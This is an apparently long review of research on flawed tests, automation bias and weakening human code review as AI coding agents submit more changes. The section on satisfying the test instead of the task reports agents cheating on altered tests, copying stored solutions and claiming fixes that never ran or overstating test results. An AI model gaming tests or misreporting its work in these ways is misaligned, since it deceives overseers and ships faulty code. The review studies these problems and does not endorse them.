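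OpenAI reported two audits of faulty benchmark tests in 2026. In February, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions, and recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the result does not show that nearly 60% of the benchmark's tests are flawed, as Guan and colleagues say. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the tasks it did not cover may also have faults.

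In July, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to Aggarwal and Hu, that estimate was based on an automated review, which found 27.4%, and on human annotators, who found 34.1%. Overly strict tests were one of the main causes.

In a November study, Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They gave each report and its tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a task as overspecified if both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. By this measure, 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were overspecified. On tasks labelled in earlier human audits, this method found 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

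They then had Claude loosen the strict requirements and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Some of these could be wrong patches that passed only because the tests were weaker. For comparison, the researchers forced Claude to loosen the tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The large difference suggests that many of the 61% were correct all along.

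The same collection can contain some tests that are too strict and others that are too lenient. Of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. In their sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. After they added one missing requirement to a problem report, the model solved that task in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

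A test that fails on correct code wastes a company's time and can also make the code worse. An agent whose correct patch fails the test will usually edit it again, and it may replace correct behaviour with whatever makes the test pass. Developers who often see such failures may also stop taking test failures seriously, including those that point to a real fault.

All these rates come from open-source repair tasks, where the tests were usually written to confirm one particular fix. A company's test suite may cover more, if it has grown over many years, or it may cover much less. The rates are weak evidence about work outside software, which seldom has such tests.

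### Satisfying the test instead of the task

An agent can also make a test pass without doing the task, for example by changing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The result alone may not show whether this has happened. Qwen's flush patch would look the same whether the model had misunderstood the command or taken the easiest way to pass the test.

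ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering the tests so that they contradict the written task. An agent can then pass only by violating its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version based on SWE-bench. This suggests that when a company's test is wrong, an agent may well follow the test instead of the request. The figure doesn't predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where a legitimate solution normally exists.

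Models can also pass tests by copying existing solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied the solution from a project's stored history of changes. Copied patches may work perfectly, but a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem nobody has solved before.

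Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at between 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. Deployers face the same choice when they calculate an agent's success rate from its test results, but they will not know this unless someone reads the runs.

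Agents also misreport their test results. In one of Gao's experiments, a Devstral agent broke a part of Django that the test software needed, so neither of the two requested tests could start. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao also tested a helper script for coding agents that could end with the message "all tests clean" when a necessary program was missing and no test had run. Gao set up this failure deliberately, but missing programs are fairly common.

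A model can report a test's verdict correctly and still make milder errors of this kind. Gao gave two models the records of 16 tests and asked them to report the results and what they established. The models returned 122 usable verdicts of pass, fail or unknown, and all were correct. Yet 16 of the responses misstated facts about the test, and another 11 claimed more than the test had shown. When a manager reads that a repair is complete because its test passed, the report may be correct about the test result but call the repair complete without enough evidence.

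Developers also use hidden tests as rewards when training agents. A model trained on SWE-Gym's original tests would receive rewards for many wrong patches. When Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of these patches, the trained model's later scores did not change detectably. But those scores also depended on hidden tests, which may have missed an improvement.

### CrowdStrike: an automated check at scale

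Automated checks failed in similar ways before companies used AI agents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The failure did not involve generative AI. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

CrowdStrike's software detects attacks using small, frequently updated files. Earlier in 2024, the company had introduced a new kind of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first released rules all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

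The July update contained a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. An automated checker, the Content Validator, approved the rule because the checker was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. When customers' computers tried to read the 21st value, they read memory outside the list and crashed.

The wildcard tests did not cover a rule that used the 21st field, and the checker was built on the same mistaken assumption as the rule, much as the shop's test used the same time zone as the agent. CrowdStrike had also released several rules of the same kind since March without trouble, but none of them had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work. In its preliminary review, the company listed those successes and its trust in the checker among the reasons for releasing the July update.

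## What do experiments show about people who rely on automated reviews?

CrowdStrike released its faulty update partly because an automated checker had approved it. People who trust such a system can make two kinds of mistake. They make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A code reviewer might accept a duplicated routine (commission) or overlook a missing test (omission), according to *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Diomidis Spinellis, 2026). The approver at the online shop made an error of omission, because the automated review mentioned only a variable name.

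Automation bias is the tendency to miss problems that an automated aid doesn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and process control, where people increasingly supervise machines instead of operating them by hand. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or ignoring it when it would help. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid missed events it did not flag, which people without it tended to notice. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found such errors among experts as well as novices.

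A pilot can check a doubtful alert against another instrument, but a code reviewer often has no second source to check. Spinellis adds that programmers who write a change by hand have to understand the code, or the change will not work. A reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests without understanding it, and nothing will reveal this. He suspects that junior programmers are most at risk, but he infers this from general psychology, not from experiments on code review.

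### Starting from an automated review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on automated advice in code review. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, but some were bugs. The researchers left out bugs that would crash a program because those would have been too easy to spot.

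The experiment produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked without help. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, whose comments they could keep, edit or delete. In the third, the researchers imitated a future tool that misses nothing important. They wrote a review that listed every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told developers it was automatic.

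| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues kept (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
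| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. The averages in the table give a lower share, 81%, probably because the 89% figure counts every review equally and developers deleted more from the longer ones. Both figures show that developers accepted most of the advice, but not that they were wrong to do so. The experiment included no planted false comments, so it provides little evidence about errors of commission.

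In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who received an automated review found very few of the planted issues it had missed. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as without any help. The researchers conclude that seeing the automated review biased the developers' search.

Suppose the automated review contains a share m of the issues, and the developer keeps all of those and finds a share u of the rest. The final review then contains m + (1 - m)u. With m = 42% and a total of 50%, u is only 14%, although developers without help found half of all planted issues. Had they found half of the issues GPT-4 missed, the total would have been 71%. (This mixes an average with a median, so it is only a rough guide.)

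But u could also be low because the remaining issues were hard to find. If GPT-4 and the developers tend to notice the same obvious faults, a developer who searches as carefully as ever will still add little to GPT-4's list. The results for the complete review also give some reason to doubt that people simply stop looking. Developers who received it added an average of 5.6 further issues, and developers without help reported about as many issues beyond the planted ones, judging by the averages.

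The sample was small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. Their statistical model found practically no effect of GPT-4's review on the chance of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide enough that the review could have halved the odds or doubled them. Larger studies might therefore find a difference, although having GPT-4's review did not increase the number of serious issues found in these 24 reviews.

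### Where the reviewers commented

Developers who worked without help commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, so the totals differed because developers with an automated review tended to comment on the same lines as one another. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since two people who receive the same list and keep most of it will write similar reviews even if both also read the rest of the program carefully.

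The overlap matters to a company whatever its cause, because a second reviewer is most useful for finding what the first one missed. If both start from the same automated review, the company pays for two people whose reviews vary less than if each had read the code independently.

The additional comments were mostly minor. In one, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and suggested that it might benefit from explanatory comments. In another program, it missed that a function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the others that people found without help averaged 1.8, and the others GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The raters often differed by one point, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little, but the planted issues were clearly more serious than the rest.

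Developers took longer on average with the automated reviews, though the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even a correct comment takes time to read and compare with the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, which also took longer on average to close with automated reviews. Developers in that study acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant.

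### What a better tool would change

The researchers used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and gave it only a one-sentence request and the text of a program. Current review agents can read the surrounding project and run development tools. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how many faults an automated review finds in 2026, but it may still be a reasonable guide to how people treat the comments they get.

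If u stayed at 14%, final reviews written with a tool that flagged 80% of issues would contain about 83% of them. That is far more than the 50% that developers found by themselves, but less than the 90% they would reach with the tool if they searched for the remaining issues as well as they do without help. A company could thus gain from an automated reviewer even if its staff became less watchful.

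It is also unclear whether automation is what steers people. Tufano and colleagues did not test how developers responded to the same comments from a colleague, and they describe two earlier experiments in which human or accidental cues had similar effects. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 people review the same changes with the files in different orders, and people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. Spadini and colleagues showed some of their 85 participants comments that other reviewers had already made, which helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Reviewers' attention is evidently easy to direct, for better or worse, and an automated review is one of several things that can direct it.

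### Accepting a wrong revision

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of commission directly in a larger experiment, which asked 385 participants to review a set of changes. Part of the task was to accept or reject a proposed revision, a ready-made replacement for a few lines of code that sites such as GitHub let a developer accept with a single click. Some revisions were correct and others wrong. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI.

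Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the study found no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

The experiment did not find that the AI label led people to accept more wrong revisions, which is evidence against the popular claim that people trust code because a machine wrote it. Labels may still matter, since an experiment can miss a small effect. But the result suggests that a company worried about over-reliance should pay more attention to how hard a change is to check than to whether reviewers know its source.

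Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it increases mental effort and uncertainty, which may lead reviewers to rely on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion is available. Research on other decision aids supports this. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarizes evidence that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes a lot of effort.

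A simpler explanation is that faults in complex code are harder to find with or without a suggestion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group to look for the same fault in code that nobody had offered as a solution. The effect matters in practice even if the simpler explanation is right, because agents now produce changes much larger than a single revision.

### What an AI label does to attention

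Other experiments suggest that an AI label makes people slightly more careful, if it has any effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Huang and colleagues told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written a pull request, and the students accepted those attributed to the machine less often. The difference was small, and the "machine" was an automated repair tool from before large language models. Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair AI-generated code. Those who knew that AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better.

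Tang's participants had to repair the code themselves, whereas an approver only has to click a button. An approver who suspects a fault but can't find one may still approve the change. A label could therefore increase checking in one experiment and leave decisions unchanged in another without the results conflicting.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to study how reviewers treat code labelled as AI-generated. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw the label on lines that others saw without it, so differences in code quality could not explain the results.

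Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, in the most demanding section, which was 25 lines long, but made no meaningful difference for very short or simple code. It had no detectable effect on how far participants' eyes jumped between points, the study's measure of thoroughness. Short jumps indicate line-by-line reading, and long ones skimming.

Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data show only that they spent more time on it. The extra time may also have come from the label itself, which highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they had used that prompt, and some compared the code with it as if it were a specification. At the online shop, this comparison would have confirmed that codes expire at midnight without raising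 the question of which time zone applies.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not measure how many the participants found. Longer looks may mean that people check better or that they take longer to reach the same verdict.

Surveys call for caution because what reviewers said differed from what they did. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 65% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one. These answers show that few experienced reviewers openly trust code because an AI wrote it, but not how often the same reviewers block a change when the queue is long and the code looks fine.

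### Confidence in one's own AI-assisted work

People may judge AI output differently when they have asked for it themselves. In 2022, before coding agents were in common use, Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, participants with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

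*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) reports that, on all questions but one, participants with an AI assistant rated their incorrect answers as more correct than participants without one did. Those who trusted the assistant most also tended to have less secure solutions. Trust may have led them to check less, or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant and written weaker code. One participant wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

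Tufano and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of automated reviews on confidence. Their participants judged somebody else's program, and the automated review pointed out problems instead of offering a solution. Perry's participants had a working answer that they had helped produce. An employee who directs a coding agent and then approves its change is in the same position. Assistants in 2022 were much weaker than current ones, so their failure rate is out of date, but people may still be overconfident when a modern agent makes a mistake.

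People also misjudge how much effort an AI saves them. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read short Java programs, with Google's Gemini available for half of them. A small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and the students pressed a button each time. A slower response presumably meant that the reading required more mental effort.

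The students responded 11% more slowly when Gemini was available but did not report a higher workload. They did no better on questions about the programs, although most scores in both conditions were too high to reveal an improvement. Some students began to skim the code or read only Gemini's explanation. They said they checked explanations of complicated programs against their own reading but accepted explanations of simple ones without checking.

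That sounds like a sensible way to divide attention, but it conflicts with Singh and colleagues' observation that people accepted more wrong revisions in complex code. Perhaps people check complex code more but still miss more errors because it is much harder to follow. White and colleagues tested understanding, not the ability to find faults, and novices may behave differently from professional reviewers.

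### What about a passing test suite?

The experiments described so far varied the comments that reviewers received, the difficulty of the code, its label or the help available, but none varied whether a test passed. Tufano's participants could run some basic tests in every condition. Khojah and colleagues left tests out so that participants would concentrate on the code.

An eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues found, according to Khojah and colleagues, that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a patch was labeled as automated. They may have been checking whether the tests were good enough, or using them as a substitute for reading the code. Two participants in Khojah and colleagues' own study differed in how much they trusted tests. An engineer with eight years of experience said they would glance at AI-generated code for something "absolutely stupid" and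 otherwise "depend on the test cases". A developer with two years of experience thought such code might pass the tests "but still be logically wrong".

Practitioners in the survey of 239 seem closer to the second view. They were less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-authored changes, and 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be sufficient, compared with 29% for human-authored changes. They also said they gave a higher priority to inspecting the tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), another paper based on the same survey, reports how willing respondents would be to proceed with eight kinds of change without further explanation. Respondents had to assume that the automated tests had passed for both human and AI authors, so the results can show how authorship affects willingness to proceed after a pass,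 but not how the pass itself affects it.

Inspecting the tests would help only if reviewers examined what the tests check. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), an observational study of projects on GitHub, found that reviewers' comments on test code tended to concern formatting and naming. Such comments would not reveal a weak assertion. Reviewers of projects on Gerrit, another review platform, more often questioned the tests' logic. GitHub reviewers were also more likely to overlook test code when much other code had changed. The study does not show whether people treat AI-written tests differently.

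Experiments in other fields make it plausible that people rely too much on passing tests. According to the summary in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, people rely more on automated advice when checking it takes more effort. A list of passed tests takes seconds to read, while the code may take an hour. The summary also reports that explanations can increase reliance on an AI whether or not it is right. A confidently worded message from an agent that its tests passed might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

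The literature review *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025) describes tools that show a program's behaviour while a developer edits it. These tools may reduce both over-reliance and unjustified rejection, because they make checking easier. A test suite usually reports only a pass or a fail, so it gives a developer no chance to object if, for example, a discount code expires at four in the afternoon in Vancouver.

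Tests also differ from most advice because they run the code, so relying on them is often reasonable. In the earlier example, where 12% of passing patches were wrong, a reviewer who accepted every passing patch would be right 88% of the time. The number of wrong changes people approve is therefore not enough to show that passing tests made them careless.

A direct experiment would give reviewers the same faulty change with a passing test result, a failing result or no result. If they found fewer faults after a pass than with no result, the pass would have weakened their checking. The experiment would also need to include correct changes, to show whether reviewers who ignore a pass also reject good work. The tests should have realistic gaps, and some reviewers should be able to read the tests while others see only the result. Without such a comparison, researchers can only infer how a passing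 result affects reviewers from the evidence on automated comments and complex revisions.

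## Does human review weaken as agents submit more code?

Each participant in the code review experiments looked at only a few programs, so the results can't show how someone behaves after the fiftieth change from the same agent. With practice, a reviewer may learn which changes need attention, or may stop paying attention because most changes turn out fine. Records from GitHub and from one software company show how approvals and comments changed over many months, but they seldom show which of the approved changes were wrong.

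### Four hundred reviewers in 2025

The most direct evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which compares each reviewer's early reviews of pull requests opened by coding agents with their late ones. The study uses AIDev, a public dataset of such pull requests on GitHub, limited to projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). It covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and who together submitted 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025. A GitHub review can approve a change, request changes or only leave comments.

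| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Comparing halves gives a smaller overall rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This comparison is safer because it is unclear from the paper whether the last tenth contains everyone's latest reviews or mainly those of the busiest reviewers.

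Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, meaning that people inspect agents' code less after many reviews without problems.

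### Better code would raise approvals too

The study did not measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025, so approval rates may have risen because the code improved. If a reviewer always approves 70% of an agent's sound changes and none of its faulty ones, an increase in the share of sound changes from 40% to 60% raises the approval rate from 28% to 42%. This is almost exactly the rise in the table, with no change in how strict the reviewer is.

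The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time. They found that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly with the date. However, experience and time increase together for any one reviewer, and half of the 400 reviewers had submitted no more than about 17 reviews, which is very little data for separating the two effects. The researchers also found that agents' changes did not get smaller. This makes it less likely that the later changes were simply easier to review, but the later changes may still have been better without being smaller.

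The fall in approvals of human-written changes would be surprising if reviewers had simply grown tired of rejecting code, but not if agents had improved. Developers may also have given agents the easy work and kept the difficult changes for themselves, which would lower approvals of human-written code. The monthly figures cover the whole pool of reviewers, and only 26 people reviewed enough of the agents' changes in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually.

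The approval rate is also a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a pull request is approved after two reviews with comments, one in three of its reviews is an approval, compared with one in two if it is approved after only one review with comments. Agents that need fewer rounds of correction would therefore raise the approval rate even if reviewers approved the same pull requests.

Yu and colleagues put the most weight on the comments, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect as closely as before. Part of the link is automatic, though, because approvals normally come with fewer comments than reviews that ask for corrections. If approvals stayed at an average of 0.3 comments and all other reviews at 1.3, the rise in approvals alone would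 lower the overall average from 1.02 to 0.88, about two thirds of the recorded fall.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The researchers infer that changes waited longer in the queue and that people spent less time reading them. The figure includes nights, meetings and other work, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

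Approval rose clearly only for GitHub Copilot's changes, by 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin it rose by 3.8 points, but the interval includes zero. For Codex and Cursor it stayed about the same, and both had few reviewers. Among people who reviewed several agents, approval of Copilot, Devin and Codex rose by similar amounts, but this result is based on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

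Habituation is still plausible, and it would fit what psychologists have found about automation in other fields. But reviewers who responded sensibly to better code could have produced the same records. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed comment threads in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. They found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on human-written code, which is some evidence against indifference. However, their data include only changes that received comments, which excludes any approved without comment.

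### Why cautious reviewers may still approve more

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, most reviewers reported lower initial trust in AI-authored changes. Half said they apply stricter scrutiny to them, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving one, while 27.6% said they require about the same amount and 11.3% less.

These answers concern initial trust, so they can be true even if approvals are rising. In January 2025, reviewers in AIDev's projects approved agents' changes less often than human-written ones. They could have started with doubts and approved more as the changes improved. But the survey only slightly supports the idea that experience removes such doubts. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored changes reported a marginally smaller gap in trust, and the difference between groups with different amounts of experience was not significant.

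A strict reviewer will also approve more changes if more of them arrive with good evidence. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues report that the same respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-authored change depending on whether it was limited in scope, came with an explanation of why it suited the project and evidence beyond the automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. The respondents did not reject AI-authored changes as a category. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when these conditions are not met.

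Fewer comments may not mean less checking either. Respondents ranked eight review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human-authored changes to 4.91 for AI-authored ones, while writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06. A reviewer who runs an agent's change, finds that it works and approves it without comment would look careless in GitHub's records. The ranks show only the order of activities, so total checking time could have gone up or down.

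One possible explanation is that people describe the review they would like to do rather than the one they do when many changes are waiting. Of the 158 respondents who found AI-authored changes harder to approve and explained why, 27% mentioned the size or number of the changes, or the overload they cause.

### When each reviewer has twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this overload at a mid-sized business software firm, whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, which makes the study much better evidence than a survey by a firm that sells review tools.

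Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this growth, since the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. Reviewers had to handle the extra changes whatever the cause. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

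| Share of pull requests with | Before the growth | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests also grew, the amount of unreviewed code rose steeply. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in the earlier period, it handled about 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99. The number with a written human comment also grew, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but that work covered a smaller share of what went into the product.

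The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read the code carefully and find nothing wrong, so the doubling does not prove rubber-stamping. But if reviewers had kept finding faults in the same share of reviews, the number of reviews with comments should also have grown. That share may have fallen because reviewers read less carefully, because the code improved, or because the automated reviewer had already caught the faults.

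The company's figures suggest that workload matters more than growing indifference to AI-written code. After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-authored were as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. Review weakened across the company, not just for code with the AI label. However, the label is imperfect, and by the end it covered about 90% of all changes, leaving little other code for comparison.

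Waiting times inside the company also help interpret the delays on GitHub. The slowest tenth of changes took longer and longer during 2025, then sped up in 2026. Changes that a human reviewed with comments did not return to their earlier speed. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped that kind of review, and late in the period the company began to let some through with an AI review and automatic approval.

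This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target, so other companies may see a smaller increase. But open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the projects of 224 organisations in early 2024 with the same projects between late 2025 and June 2026. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. The second group probably includes some AI-written code that left no trace, but the fall in both groups again suggests the cause is not specific to agents' code.

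Comments per line can exaggerate a loss of attention. If a reviewer leaves two comments on a 100-line change and two on a later 200-line change, the rate halves although the reviewer has written just as much. In the same projects, the share of changes with a formal human review held steady at about 80% where there was no trace of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower where there was a trace, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave every contributor equal weight. Human review did decline for a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the year.

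Some projects have responded to the extra work by becoming stricter. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors in 294 open-source projects was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. A company can't easily turn away its own engineers this way.

### Changes that no person reviews

Many changes submitted by agents never reach a reviewer, so reviewer carelessness can affect only some of them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most agbents' pull requests in AIDev received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they often gave the agent further instructions instead of assessing its work separately. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports the study's figure for pull requests with no record of human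 review as 61.4%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that projects also closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the project's code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes that people wrote without AI. An employee who uses an agent to change another team's software is in a similar position to these contributors, and is less likely than that team to spot a mistake in the change.

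The averages depend heavily on which agent people use. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found review records in AIDev for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Projects merged 18,004 of Codex's 21,799 pull requests, so at least 93% of its merged changes had no review record. Somebody may still have read them, since a developer who asks Codex for a change can inspect the result before opening the pull request and then merge it alone without leaving a formal review. The dataset may also be incomplete.

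Automated reviewers make up for some of the missing human review, but their comments have less effect. In the 300 projects that Zhong and colleagues examined, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. In 94% of the cases where an AI agent was the first to comment on agent-written code, it was commenting on its own work. It could therefore repeat any misunderstanding it had when writing the code, as the shop's agent did in its test.

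### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that revert an earlier one declined slightly. It might have risen if weaker review had let many more faults through, since developers might have had to undo more changes. The share of pull requests eventually merged stayed roughly level, drifting from 91% to 85%, but that figure depends on the reviewers' own decisions and cannot show whether they were right.

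The revert rate is roughly the share of merged changes that are faulty, multiplied by the share of those faults that somebody notices in time and the share of noticed faults that developers fix by reverting. If 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice half of the faults and revert half of those they notice, the revert rate is 1%. If 8% are faulty and people notice only a quarter but still revert half of those, the rate is also 1%, even though unnoticed faults have tripled from 2% of changes to 6%.

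A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a surge of obvious failures, such as a checkout page that stops working. It provides little evidence about faults like the one in the shop's discount code, which only a few customers in Vancouver would notice. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, particularly once other code depends on it. Even a constant rate means more failures when volume triples. At the company, reverts per developer rose, although more slowly than pull requests.

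Reverts are not the only kind of repair, so the researchers also checked whether the author of an AI-labelled change opened a bug fix in the same project within one or two weeks. These authors opened more fixes afterwards, but also more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data did not show which files a fix changed, and the check excluded repairs made by colleagues or after two weeks.

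Other measures are less reassuring. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used a tool that inspects code without running it to look for problems introduced by 1,210 merged bug fixes from agents. Most of the problems concerned maintainability. Bugs were less common but often severe, and the study concludes that a successful merge is not a reliable sign of good code. Rahman and Shihab, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that developers modify agents' code less often than human-written code. When they do, they correct it more often than they adapt it to new needs, a pattern not found in human-written code.

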